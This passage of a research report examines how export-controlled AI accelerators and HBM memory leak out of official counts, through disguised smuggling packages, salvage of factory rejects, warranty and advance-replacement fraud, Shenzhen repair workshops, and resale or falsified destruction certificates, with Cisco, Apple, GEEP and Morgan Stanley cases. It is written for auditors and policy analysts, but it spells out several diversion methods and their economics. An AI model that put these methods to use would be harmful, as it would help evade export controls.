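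In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed the trade had stopped. They had reported it privately in late January and publicly in April, and revenue had since returned to normal. They warned that HBM might still be arriving by other routes. Their article says the controls cover memory more advanced than HBM2E, which conflicts with their allegation, since uncontrolled memory would not need to be disguised. TechRadar gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A Samsung HBM2E stack has a bandwidth of 410 gigabytes per second and an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 3.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so the rule did cover it.

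The trade was probably small compared with what Samsung shipped openly. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. The remaining 1.6 million came from all other suppliers and routes, so the CoAsia shipments could not have exceeded that number if the total includes them. At eight stacks each, 1.6 million stacks would equip 200,000 Ascend 910Cs.

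Teardowns of Huawei's products don't establish how it obtained the memory. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart several Ascend 910Cs and found older-generation HBM as well as parts from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Stacks bought before December 2024 would look the same as diverted ones. In February 2026, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* still described Huawei as relying mainly on its stockpile, most of it from Samsung.

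### The method returns with newer memory

In November 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that smugglers were using the same method with HBM3E. A man with a background in the Korean chip industry runs a design company whose processors are too weak for any data centre, which gives him a reason to order memory. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the memory to the processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers and commuters then carry them to Shenzhen, where workshops remove the memory.

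A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. The workshops have a high failure rate because poorly controlled heating warps or cracks the stacks, according to *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Demand comes mainly from Huawei's customers, some of whom Huawei has told to find their own memory. SK hynix says it complies with US and Korean export controls and has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

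If The Information's sources are right, Wang's claim that recovery is impossible is wrong, at least for packages built to be taken apart. But TechRadar notes that the report relies on anonymous dealers and has no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The $4,000 price is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's own prices. At $4,000 each, the six to eight stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $24,000 to $32,000, or 65% to 86% of the chip's suggested price of roughly $37,000. Huawei presumably pays much less than $4,000 a stack for most of its memory.

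Brokers sell chips taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian-language account of The Information's report on HBM smuggling into China. The account doesn't specify which chips these are. If they are HBM stacks, workshops can remove them from an ordinary package even though Nvidia didn't design its accelerators to be taken apart, and a rejected package would be just as good a source.

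### Which rejects are worth diverting

Salvage pays when enough stacks survive it. If a stack costs *b* to obtain and *k* to move, remove and test, and a working one sells for *v*, the trade covers its costs when the surviving share *s* satisfies

$$s > \frac{b + k}{v}$$

HBM on the Chinese grey market costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Assuming a fourfold difference, a smuggler pays about $1,000 for a new stack that sells for $4,000. With an assumed $200 of other costs per stack, 30% of the stacks have to survive for the smuggler to break even. Someone who buys a rejected package as scrap, at perhaps $50 per stack, needs only 6% to survive. At a selling price of $500, closer to the price a year earlier, the same scrap buyer would need 50%. The rise in memory prices has therefore made it worthwhile to steal rejects that were previously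 worth little more than their metal.

| Reject | What still works | What a buyer needs | Appeal to a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead die | Nothing | – | None |
| Die that misses its specification | Much of the computing | Interposer, memory, packaging plant, board and firmware | Low |
| Stack that misses its speed target | Full capacity at lower speed | A processor with a matching interface and a packaging plant | High |
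| Stack with broken bonds | Some layers or none | A controller that can skip the gaps | Low |
| Package with one faulty part | Up to all the other parts | A workshop to recover and test the memory | Rises with the price of HBM |
| Engineering sample | Usually most functions | Suitable drivers | High, but few exist |
| Working part falsely recorded as failed | Everything | Only what a normal buyer needs | Highest |

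A thief doesn't need to salvage a working part that was falsely recorded as a reject, but does need someone inside the factory or warehouse. A Shenzhen broker reportedly built up contacts who could take memory out of Samsung's and SK hynix's legitimate supply chains, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. The article doesn't explain how they do it, but recording the memory as rejected would be one way to hide the theft. US export rules use a 1% threshold for discrepancies in HBM sent out for packaging.

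Real rejects could supply only a modest amount of memory. At six stacks each, the 31,000 to 111,000 failed packages per million accelerators contain 186,000 to 666,000 stacks. If a quarter of the stacks survived removal, they would equip about 5,800 to 20,800 accelerators that use eight each. Patel and colleagues expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese makers could supply memory for some 600,000 accelerators, which would take 4.8 million stacks. Salvage would add between 1% and 8% to those totals only if every failed package reached a workshop.

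## How can repair and warranty replacement put an extra unit into circulation?

A warranty customer can obtain an extra accelerator by falsely reporting that a working one has failed. If the seller accepts the report and ships a replacement, the customer can sell the original, which the records now list as broken. Diverting a working part from a factory requires inside help, but this doesn't, because the customer already holds the accelerator.

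### From fault report to scrap

Who handles a fault depends on who built the server. Nvidia supports the complete AI servers it sells under the name DGX. For an accelerator in another company's server, Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025) says Nvidia will help with the diagnosis, but the customer has to take the RMA to the server maker. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says in its *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* that GPUs are covered by the terms of their original manufacturer or the purchase order, and it asks customers to start with the distributor or integrator that sold them the machine. One failed accelerator can therefore leave records at several companies, each with its own case number.

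The steps are similar everywhere:

1. **Fault report.** The customer opens a case and identifies the unit. Supermicro, an American server maker, asks for the invoice number and date, the model, the serial number and the reason for the return.
2. **Authorization.** At Nvidia, a support engineer confirms that the customer has a support contract and troubleshoots the fault before starting an RMA. The unit is still in the customer's rack, so the evidence of failure comes from the customer's own machine.
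3. **Shipment.** The customer packs the unit, marks the box with the RMA number and hands it to a carrier. This is the first change of custody, and the second comes when the carrier delivers the box to the repair centre.
4. **Diagnosis.** The repair centre tests the unit. Sometimes it finds nothing wrong, a result the trade calls "no trouble found".
5. **Repair, replacement or scrap.** The repair centre returns the unit, sends a different one, or gives the customer credit. A unit beyond repair goes to a recycler, which is a further change of custody.

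A unit that one customer returns may go to another customer. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) allows the company to use new or refurbished units as replacements.

The serial number can become separated from the chip in the last two steps. The number on the label normally identifies the module, while the chip's identity is stored in its fuses. If a repair centre moves a working package to a new circuit board, it may give the module a new number or reprint the old one. If it refurbishes a returned module for stock, it can reactivate the old number or issue another. A count based on serial numbers may then show a failed accelerator back in service, or a new one that no factory made. Supermicro voids its warranty if someone removes or alters the identification markings, but that rule binds customers, so an auditor still needs to know what the repair centre does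 with those markings.

### When the replacement ships first

In the simplest arrangement, the customer returns the failed unit and then receives a replacement. For networking equipment, Nvidia calls this a "Factory RMA" in its *References and Guidelines*. The customer is short a unit for days or weeks, and a server missing an accelerator may be idle for all that time.

Nvidia's DGX terms provide for *advance replacement*, in which the replacement may ship before the failed part comes back. Nvidia ships it by the next business day after approving the RMA, and customers can pay for delivery within four hours. Nvidia's DGX support datasheet from March 2026 still includes next-business-day advance replacement in the three years of support that come with a new system, although it isn't available in every region.

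The customer then has ten days to hand the old part to the carrier. If the customer misses that deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices the customer at the current list price, unless it has extended the deadline or waived the return.

Suppose a customer buys a working accelerator, A, and falsely reports it dead. The seller ships a replacement, B. The ledger below compares the seller's records with the number of working units outside the seller's possession.

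| Event | In service, according to the seller | Working units outside the seller's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Customer buys A | 1 | 1 |
| Customer reports A dead and receives B | 1, with A due back | 2 |
| *Possible ending:* A comes back | 1 | 1 |
| *Possible ending:* A stays away and the customer pays for B | 2 | 2 |
| *Possible ending:* the seller waives the return and records A as scrap | 1 | 2 |
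| *Possible ending:* a dead unit or a fake comes back as A | 1 | 2 |

In the last two endings the records balance, because the customer received two units, has one in service, and can show one declared exit.

A customer who keeps A and pays for B has acquired another accelerator without placing an order, and the seller may not have run the checks it applies to new sales. The charge deters only customers who can't resell A for more than the list price of B, and smugglers exist because buyers in China will pay more than that. The charge protects the seller's income, but the count stays accurate only if the seller reports the missing return to whoever keeps the count.

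With advance replacement, even honest customers hold both the failed unit and its replacement for a while. In the high case of 75,000 advance replacements a year per million accelerators, a ten-day overlap would leave about 2,050 extra units outstanding at any time. With 5,000 replacements, it would leave about 140. An auditor comparing shipments with installed units needs a list of open RMAs to explain the gap. The order of shipment and return may also matter legally, because the United States has an export exception for replacement parts, License Exception RPL.

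### Standard terms at the server makers

Server makers publish similar rules, but some make exceptions for accelerators. Dell's *In Services Parts Return* generally gives customers ten days to send back a defective part. HPE allows up to 30 days under its parts exchange service, and the old part becomes HPE's property. MiTAC, another Taiwanese server maker, offers advance replacement for fully configured servers in its *General Warranty* but excludes accelerators in the OAM format, an open standard for modules. Customers have to send those to a service centre in the United States or Taiwan for repair. Penguin Solutions (2024), which builds computing clusters, also refuses advance replacement for GPUs.

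| Seller | Does a replacement ship first? | Time allowed for the return | If the old part doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (DGX) | Yes | 10 days | Invoice at list price, unless waived |
| Dell | Depends on the contract | 10 days | Charge for the part or suspension of warranty service |
| HPE (parts exchange) | Yes | At most 30 days | Bill at full list price |
| Supermicro (GPU systems) | Yes, in the first year | 30 days | Customer owes the value of the replacement |
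| MiTAC (configured servers) | Yes, except OAM modules | 10 business days | Full cost of the part, and possible loss of advance replacement |
| Penguin Solutions (GPUs) | No | Old unit goes first | No replacement at risk |

Supermicro's warranty covers only products it makes, so the accelerators inside its servers may come under different terms. Large cloud companies buy most of the chips and presumably negotiate their own contracts, which are private.

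Nvidia's support contracts require customers on its enterprise plan to supply an inventory each year, which Nvidia may audit on site. The clause is meant for billing, so it penalizes customers who own more equipment than they pay to support. A diverter instead pays to support accelerators that are on the inventory but no longer there. An on-site audit could reveal this, but an auditor working for the billing department has little reason to pursue a customer who has overpaid.

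### Customers who may keep the failed unit

Some customers can't let a failed component leave the building because it might hold secret data, and several sellers offer these customers the right to keep it. This concern is weaker for accelerators than for disks, since HBM loses its contents when the power goes off, but some organizations won't release any component that has been used for classified work.

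Under Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024), a technician confirms the failure, Dell ships a replacement, and the customer keeps the old GPU. The service covers one repair per server over the contract. It also covers no more than 5% of the customer's covered GPUs, with a minimum of one. A customer with 10,000 covered GPUs could keep up to 500, enough for 62 eight-GPU servers. The customer is responsible for disposing of the old GPUs, and the terms don't require proof of disposal.

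Dell's *Sensitive Data Stays Completely Within Your Control* (2024) describes a service that lets customers pay a fee to keep a failed GPU instead of returning it. The service seems to be meant for the US government. Dell marked the document "Federal", and its general retention service for PowerEdge servers excludes GPUs, according to a 2023 service description in Chinese.

HPE has moved towards requiring the return of failed GPUs. *Keep sensitive data safe*, a 2025 HPE brochure, says that customers may not keep defective GPUs or the trays and baseboards that carry them, unless they bought the retention service before May 1, 2025. Under that service, the customer sends HPE the details from the failed part's label and is responsible for destroying the part or taking it permanently out of production. The brochure gives no reason for the change. HPE may want failed GPUs back because they have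 become valuable enough to repair, rather than because it is concerned about diversion.

Nvidia sells a retention option for "eligible components" of DGX systems, described in its *Value Add Support Services*. Under such options, the customer may keep the original unit after it is replaced, and the seller has a proper record of why it was not returned.

To limit abuse, Dell can cancel the service if a customer requests replacements well above the standard failure rate for the component. If a customer has 10,000 accelerators with a 2% annual failure rate, Dell would expect about 200 claims a year, and chance alone would usually move that number by 14 or so. Fifty false claims would stand out if nothing else affected the rate, but heat, workload and bad production batches also raise it, so a customer with 250 claims may simply have poor cooling. Dell can still judge this far better than an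 outside auditor, because it sees every customer's claims.

### Warranty frauds against Cisco and Apple

Criminals have used both weak points in the ledger, the missing return and the false return, to obtain other kinds of equipment. Vaughn Simon, a Texan whose main victim was the network equipment maker Cisco, needed only the missing return. The IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022), which reproduces the US Attorney's announcement, describes 284 false warranty claims that Simon and two accomplices sent to Cisco between November 2014 and June 2017. Cisco accepted 209 of them (74%) and shipped hardware worth more than $1.7 million, or about $8,100 per accepted claim.

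Simon filed claims under false identities, usually with genuine serial numbers of equipment he had never owned. He had no broken units to return, and he sold most of what he received. In the ledger example, this would mean accelerator A was in someone else's rack the whole time. Cisco's internal investigators noticed the pattern and called the FBI. Simon was sentenced to 15 months in prison, and another man in the same investigation was sentenced to four years and eight months.

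Requiring customers to return faulty parts didn't stop Iheanyi Frank Chinasa and Robert Kendrick Chambliss from defrauding Cisco. The two men reported faults in products supposedly under warranty, then sent back counterfeits Chinasa had made in exchange for real parts, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011). The court ordered them to pay $18.8 million in restitution.

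Those two official accounts refer only to warranties, but press reports of other cases name SMARTnet, a Cisco support contract that includes replacement parts. eWeek describes an FBI complaint against a man accused of inventing companies and receiving the parts at private mailboxes. Cisco received only 11 returns, 10 of which had little or no value. Tom's Hardware's *Couple Arrested for Allegedly Scamming Cisco* covers an indictment involving more than 21 fake companies and 80 fake names, with mailboxes in eight states. Both articles report accusations, so they are weaker evidence than the convictions.

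The Apple frauds used false returns on a larger scale. Their organizers imported counterfeit iPhones and iPads carrying the serial numbers of real devices still under warranty, returned them as broken, and received genuine replacements. The IRS's *Two Chinese nationals sentenced to federal prison* (2026) describes a ring that operated in Southern California from at least December 2015 to March 2024 and cost Apple at least $16.2 million. Its members rented dozens of mailboxes and visited as many as ten stores on some trips. They sent most of the genuine devices to China for resale.

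Haotian Sun and Pengfei Xue belonged to a group that submitted over 6,000 fake phones to Apple in a little over two years, causing a loss of more than $2.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two Foreign Nationals Sentenced for Multimillion-Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc*. In a separate case, the Justice Department reported that three brothers named Liao ran a scheme with more than 10,000 counterfeit devices. Another organizer, surnamed Jiang, received packages of 20 to 30 fake phones from Hong Kong. Law enforcement learned of his scheme in April 2017 through US Customs and Border Protection, according to the IPR Center, a US government body that coordinates work on intellectual-property crime.

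| Fraud | What went back to the seller | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and others (Cisco) | Nothing | 209 successful claims, over $1.7 million | Cisco's investigators |
| Chinasa and Chambliss (Cisco) | Counterfeit equipment | $18.8 million in restitution | Not in the announcement |
| Huang, Song and others (Apple) | Counterfeit devices | At least $16.2 million over eight years | Not in the announcement |
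| Sun, Xue and others (Apple) | Counterfeit phones | Over 6,000 phones, over $2.5 million | Not in the announcement |
| Jiang (Apple) | Counterfeit phones | Packages of 20 to 30 at a time | US customs |

Neither company could tell from a valid serial number whether the claimant had the device, and an accelerator's serial number has the same limitation. False claims would be harder to hide with H100s, though, because relatively few organizations own them and each claim involves an engineer, while an iPhone thief can hide among millions of customers and walk into another store. A counterfeit H100 would fail as soon as somebody tested it. A genuinely dead H100 bought as scrap would be harder to recognize, and a repair centre would have to compare its hardware identifier with the one recorded at the factory. If the chip is badly damaged, the identifier may be unreadable.

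Scale is another limit. Simon's group obtained between six and seven shipments a month, so collecting 1,000 accelerators would have taken almost 13 years. An operator with a real cluster of several thousand could collect that many much faster, since its genuine contracts and faults would help conceal the diversion.

### The Shenzhen repair trade

Accelerators smuggled into China can't go through this system, because Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products there. Independent workshops repair them instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, relies largely on two unnamed firms in Shenzhen. The firms said that around a dozen companies offer repairs and that their own work is mainly on H100s, along with A100s and other chips. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China.

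The first firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its advertising shows a test room that can hold 256 servers. The second firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original selling price. The work includes replacing fans and broken parts, and finding faults in circuit boards and memory.

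At full capacity, the two firms would repair 8,400 accelerators a year. It is tempting to work backward from this to the number of smuggled chips:

$$\text{fleet} = \frac{\text{repairs per year}}{\text{share needing repair each year}}$$

If 7.5% of GPUs need repair each year, the two firms are serving a fleet of 112,000, and if 0.5% do, the fleet is 1.7 million. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a rate of 20–50% a year and a fleet of 17,000 to 42,000. All of these figures leave out the other ten or so firms, and "up to 500" may be the total for a good month rather than a typical one. The repair trade is good evidence that restricted accelerators are in heavy use in China, as Reuters argues, but it isn't enough to work out how many there are.

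An Nvidia spokesperson replied that only Nvidia and its authorized partners can provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without it is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The prices in the same report cast doubt on the economic claim. A server with eight H20s, which Nvidia could then sell legally in China, was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or 125,000 yuan per accelerator. The first firm charges at most 20,000 yuan for a repair, which could be worth paying even if the repair lasts only a year or two. Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage the trade, and the repairers have one to exaggerate their success, which nobody has measured independently.

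### What a broken module is worth

Repair workshops create a market for broken modules. They can't order spare parts from Nvidia, so the obvious source of matching components is another module of the same type. Even a module that is beyond repair may still have a good circuit board, power components or memory.

Suppose a workshop buys 100 dead modules. In 60, the circuit board has failed but the package is sound, and in the other 40, the package has failed but the board is sound. If every transfer worked, the workshop could build 40 working modules and have 20 sound packages left over. If only half worked, it would still have 20 working modules. Moving a large package from one board to another is difficult, but Chinese workshops already do it with gaming cards.

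A dead module can have resale value for its small parts alone. If one module supplied components for five repairs at 15,000 yuan each, and the components accounted for 30% of the fee, its parts would be worth 22,500 yuan, or about $3,150. Its memory may add more at grey-market prices for HBM, although the memory in an older H100 is less advanced than HBM3E and would presumably sell for less.

An operator can scrap two dead accelerators and accurately record both as scrapped, and a workshop can then turn them into one that works. The number of working accelerators rises by one even though no record was false. A count that treats a failed unit as permanently lost will therefore be too low wherever repairers can buy failed units.

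Repair also keeps smuggled chips in use for longer. If 50,000 arrive each year and last three years, the number in use settles at 150,000. If repairs extend their lives to five years, that number rises to 250,000 with no increase in smuggling.

When a smuggled accelerator breaks in China, Nvidia receives no warranty claim, because the nominal owner elsewhere has no fault to report. Suppose a customer buys 1,000 accelerators and 0.5% fail each year. Over a three-year warranty, Nvidia and the server makers would expect 15 claims, and the chance of receiving none would be about three in ten million if faults are independent. For a customer with 100 accelerators, the chance is 22%, so a lack of claims is only weak evidence of smuggling. A large buyer that never reports a fault is worth visiting, although it may be using its own spares or an independent repairer. A careful smuggler could avoid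 suspicion by filing a normal number of false claims, and each successful claim would bring another accelerator.

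## What happens to AI servers after their owners retire them?

Most AI servers still work when their owners retire them. Owners may need the space and electricity for newer machines that do more computing per watt, or a lease or support contract may have ended. Unlike a rejected package or a failed module, a retired server usually needs no salvage or repair before someone else can use it.

### Where a retired server can go

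Some owners keep the server and give it easier work. ABI Research, a market research firm, describes mixed-age fleets in which older GPUs run the less urgent jobs. Even Nvidia's V100, which is almost ten years old, can run some medium-sized language models, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). A count does not need correcting when an owner reassigns a server, unless the count also tracks the server's location.

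Cloud companies announce when they will withdraw a service, but they publish much less about the hardware behind it. For example, Microsoft stopped renting out one family of V100 virtual machines in September 2025 and doesn't appear to have said publicly where those V100s went.

Other owners sell their servers, usually through a broker or an ITAD firm that tests the machines and wipes their drives. Google has reported reselling tens of millions of hardware components since 2015. A component can be a disk, a memory stick or an accelerator, so the total doesn't show how many accelerators were resold.

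A company that leased its servers returns them when the lease ends. The lessor is often a finance company with no use for them, so it leases them again or sells them. Company accounts give the value of leased equipment but not the number of machines returned.

Owners and ITAD firms also take servers apart and sell the valuable parts. Hashrate Index (2026), an industry blog, found a used board carrying eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500. The rest of such a server may go to a recycler, who can truthfully report that the server with that serial number has been scrapped. If the count tracks servers rather than accelerators, this report removes eight working accelerators from it.

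Recyclers shred what nobody will buy and recover metals such as copper and gold. The large cloud companies describe shredding mainly as a way to protect data on drives they can't wipe. They report overall recycling as percentages; Microsoft, for example, says it reused or recycled about 90% of its servers and components in 2024. That figure counts a server running in someone else's data centre the same as one ground up for its copper, so an inspector can't use it to work out how many accelerators still exist.

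Resale is lawful in most cases. A company can ordinarily sell a used accelerator to another company in the same country without a licence, and the buyer doesn't normally have to tell Nvidia or the government. The accelerator therefore stays in the count only if someone records the new owner. If each sale has a probability *r* of being recorded, the share of accelerators that are still traceable after *n* sales is

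$$r^{n}$$

A server might pass from its owner to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm, then to a broker, then to a new user. Even if the parties record 90% of transfers at each step, only 73% of servers are still traceable after all three.

### Used accelerators in 2026

In 2026, Chinese companies were paying as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000) for a server built around A100s, about three times the price in late 2025. The figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The A100 dates from 2020, so these servers are now mostly second-hand. An American crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze on chips that buyers could legally import had cut off the supply of alternatives.

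The tripling happened in the Chinese market and is a poor guide to the value of an A100 elsewhere. Between January and October 2026, the rent for an A100 rose by only 9%, compared with 54% for an H100 and 143% for an H200, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. Early in 2026, Hashrate Index thought that used A100 prices might fall by another 10–15% that year.

Most of the prices in the table are asking prices, not sale prices. The models also differ, since some A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory and others have 80. The price per accelerator assumes eight accelerators per server, and for whole servers it includes the other parts.

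| Offer | Price | Price per accelerator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refurbished A100 40GB, early 2026 | $7,800 | $7,800 | Hashrate Index |
| Used board with eight A100s, early 2026 | $14,500 | About $1,800 | Hashrate Index |
| 1,200 retired A100 40GB servers, United States, October 2026 | $59.7 million | About $6,200 | Tom's Hardware |
| A100 server in China, 2026 | Up to $82,000 | About $10,250 | Tom's Hardware |
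| Used A100 80GB server in China, without warranty | 1.16 million yuan (about $160,000) | About $20,000 | Shanghai Metals Market |

In October, Core 4 Solutions, a dealer in Minneapolis, openly offered a complete retired cluster of 300 racks and 9,600 A100s on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The dealer withdrew the offer on October 28 because the equipment was no longer available. The menow.fr article *9 600 puces Nvidia sur eBay pour 59,7 millions de dollars* notes that the withdrawal does not establish a buyer or a sale price. There is no sign of anything improper. Still, an outsider tracking A100s could have located all 9,600 that month, and no public record shows where they are now.

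The asking price works out to about $49,750 per server, roughly $32,000 less than the top Chinese price. On 1,200 servers, the difference would total $38.7 million before the cost of smuggling them.

High prices also affect when owners retire accelerators and what they do with them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers in late 2025 expected GPU rents to keep falling steeply, but rents had recovered by April 2026. An owner who can still rent out an old accelerator has a reason to keep it, which would push retirements later than a six-year depreciation schedule suggests. Owners who shred a retired accelerator give up the thousands of dollars they could get by selling it. An auditor who sees a certificate of destruction for several hundred working A100s should therefore ask why the owner didn't sell them.

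### Who issues a certificate of destruction, and on what evidence

The recycler that says it destroyed the equipment normally issues the certificate of destruction itself, based on its own records. These are a scan of serial numbers from when the truck arrived, the weight of the load, a log from the shredder, and perhaps video. If the owner hired a contractor that passed the work on, the certificate may go through two or three companies before it reaches the owner. Nobody can check the certificate against the remains, because fragments of silicon have no readable serial numbers.

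Some certificates list every item, while others give only a date and a weight. Weight is weak evidence that accelerators were scrapped. A server with eight of them can weigh more than 100 kilograms. If each module weighs 2 kilograms, a dishonest recycler could remove all eight and replace them with 16 kilograms of other scrap.

Three certification schemes are common in the industry. R2, short for Responsible Recycling, requires recyclers to track material in and out, protect data, test equipment sold for reuse, and vet the companies they sell to. e-Stewards has similar rules and also bans exports of hazardous electronic waste to developing countries. NAID AAA covers data destruction, and its auditors check things like staff screening, cameras and the size of shredded particles, sometimes on unannounced visits.

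Auditors for these schemes examine procedures and a sample of records, so a recycler can hold a valid certification and still issue a false certificate of destruction. R2 also ranks reuse above recycling, so a certified firm that receives a working accelerator should try to sell it. A data-destruction standard is satisfied once the server's drives are wiped or shredded, whatever happens to the accelerators. An owner who wants the accelerators destroyed has to put that in the contract.

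### Apple and GEEP Canada

Apple's contract with GEEP Canada, a recycler in Ontario, required GEEP from November 2014 to destroy every device within 45 days and send Apple certificates of destruction. According to Apple's lawsuit, which Schwartz (2020) first reported in *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm*, GEEP received 576,916 devices from the start of 2015 to the end of 2017: 531,966 iPhones, 25,673 iPads and 19,277 watches.

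Apple had recorded the serial numbers before shipping the devices. It compared them with the serial numbers of devices active on mobile networks in China and found at least 99,975 matches, according to AppleInsider's *Apple mysteriously drops $23 million lawsuit against recycler accused of stealing iPhones*. That is 17% of the 576,916 devices. Apple couldn't detect iPads without a mobile connection or phones sold for parts this way.

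*The details on Apple's lawsuit against recycling processor* (Paben, 2020) uses court records to describe how Apple thought the scheme worked. GEEP employees moved devices to parts of the plant that the cameras didn't cover, adjusted the books to account for the missing weight, and labelled outgoing shipments "copper bearings". Buyers paid kickbacks to employees and managers, and GEEP sent Apple certificates of destruction for devices that were on their way to China. In August 2017, Apple's auditors found two bins of intact Apple Watches in an area where GEEP wasn't allowed to store them.

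Apple said GEEP had confirmed that at least 11,766 pounds of devices left the plant intact. An iPhone of the time weighed about 130 grams, so that weight equals about 41,000 phones, well under half the number Apple found by serial number. A check by weight alone would have missed most of the loss.

GEEP didn't dispute that the devices had been resold. It blamed three "rogue employees", said they had forged the destruction records to deceive both GEEP and Apple, and sued them and a scrap broker. Apple replied that the three were senior managers. No court decided who was right. Apple's suit was dismissed without costs in January 2025, one day before it would have lapsed, according to iDrop News' *Apple Drops Lawsuit Against Recycler That Resold iPhones Instead of Destroying Them*.

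It is also unclear how many of the devices were broken. Apple called them "non-functioning" in its claim, but 9to5Mac (2024), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that many of the devices Apple collects for recycling still work. Their condition made little difference for resale, because workshops could repair the broken ones.

### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm intended to resell its old equipment but mishandled the process, according to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firm paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

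In 2016 the bank closed its two main data centres and hired a moving company to remove about 4,900 devices, including some 1,000 hard drives in storage arrays. The moving company had no experience of destroying data, so it hired a specialist to wipe the drives and resell them. The bank was due 60–70% of the proceeds. The specialist kept a database of every device, which the bank could have opened at any time but never did.

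Early in the project, the moving company dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped devices to another firm. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, names the moving company as Triple Crown and the buyer as AnythingIT. The buyer thought the drives had been wiped. It issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company emailed these to the bank as certificates of destruction and kept charging for wiping.

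The bank had several chances to notice. The specialist's certificates stopped arriving, their replacements carried an unknown company's letterhead, and the bank apparently never asked for its share of the resale money. Instead, it lowered its risk rating for the moving company from "moderate" to "low" in May 2017. That October, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that he had bought some of the bank's drives in an online auction and could read its data. In June 2021 the bank recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of customer information, but most of the drives are still missing.

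Even an honest certificate can fail to match the owner's records, as a smaller job in 2017 showed. The moving company certified the destruction of 61 servers, but the bank's rules required a list of all 244 drives inside them. The serial numbers on that list didn't match the bank's, because each drive carried several and the two sides had written down different ones. By then the drives had been destroyed, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that the numbers belonged to its equipment. The same mismatch can happen with an accelerator, because the module's label and the chip's fuses can carry different numbers.

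The bank found one loss itself. While retiring about 500 small branch-office devices, it compared all its records and found 42 devices missing, some of which had been retired years earlier.

### The e-waste trackers

Between July 2014 and December 2015, the Basel Action Network (BAN), a Seattle group that campaigns against exports of toxic waste, tested recyclers by hiding GPS trackers in 200 dead printers and monitors. It left 149 with recyclers, 49 with thrift stores and 2 with retailers, according to The Intercept (2016). By May 2016, 65 of the 200 had left the country.

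Basel Action Network's *Scam Recycling* (2016) gives a final count of 69 exports among 205 tracked items. Fortune (2016) reported that 66 of these exports were possibly illegal. Resource Recycling reported that 40% of the 152 items delivered to recyclers ended up abroad, compared with 34% of all tracked items. Of the 168 recycling companies that handled a tracked item, 75 were part of a chain that led to export.

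With 152 deliveries, sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 32% and 48%. The choice of items and drop-off points matters more than sampling error. Discard Studies (2017) argued that the study was precise but not accurate, like an archer whose arrows land close together but miss the target. BAN also left out laptops, tablets and phones, which recyclers can resell at a profit. Its 40% figure is for equipment that costs money to recycle properly, so it shouldn't be applied to accelerators. The study is better evidence that customers can't tell from the drop-off point where their equipment will go.

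BAN's trackers also tested e-Stewards, the certification scheme BAN founded. They led BAN to Total Reclaim, a long-time e-Stewards partner that was secretly shipping waste abroad, according to the American Ceramic Society. The finding is more credible because BAN had an interest in protecting its own scheme's reputation. Total Reclaim's two owners later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced each to 28 months in prison. A follow-up found 16 more exports by seven companies, most of which publicly claimed never to export, according to YubaNet (2017).

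The trade has continued on a much larger scale. Basel Action Network's *Brokers of Shame Press Release*, from October 2025, estimates that ten American brokers exported more than 10,000 containers of possible e-waste between January 2023 and February 2025, worth over $1 billion in total, or about $100,000 a container. At the Chinese prices above, two A100 servers would be worth more than everything else in an average container.

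### Used Seagate drives sold as new

In January 2025 a reader of the German technology site heise online bought two Seagate server drives sold as new. Someone had reset the standard usage log, called SMART, so it showed nothing unusual. A second log, which Seagate calls FARM, had not been reset and showed that the drives had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. Replacements from another retailer had run for 22,000 hours, according to heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*.

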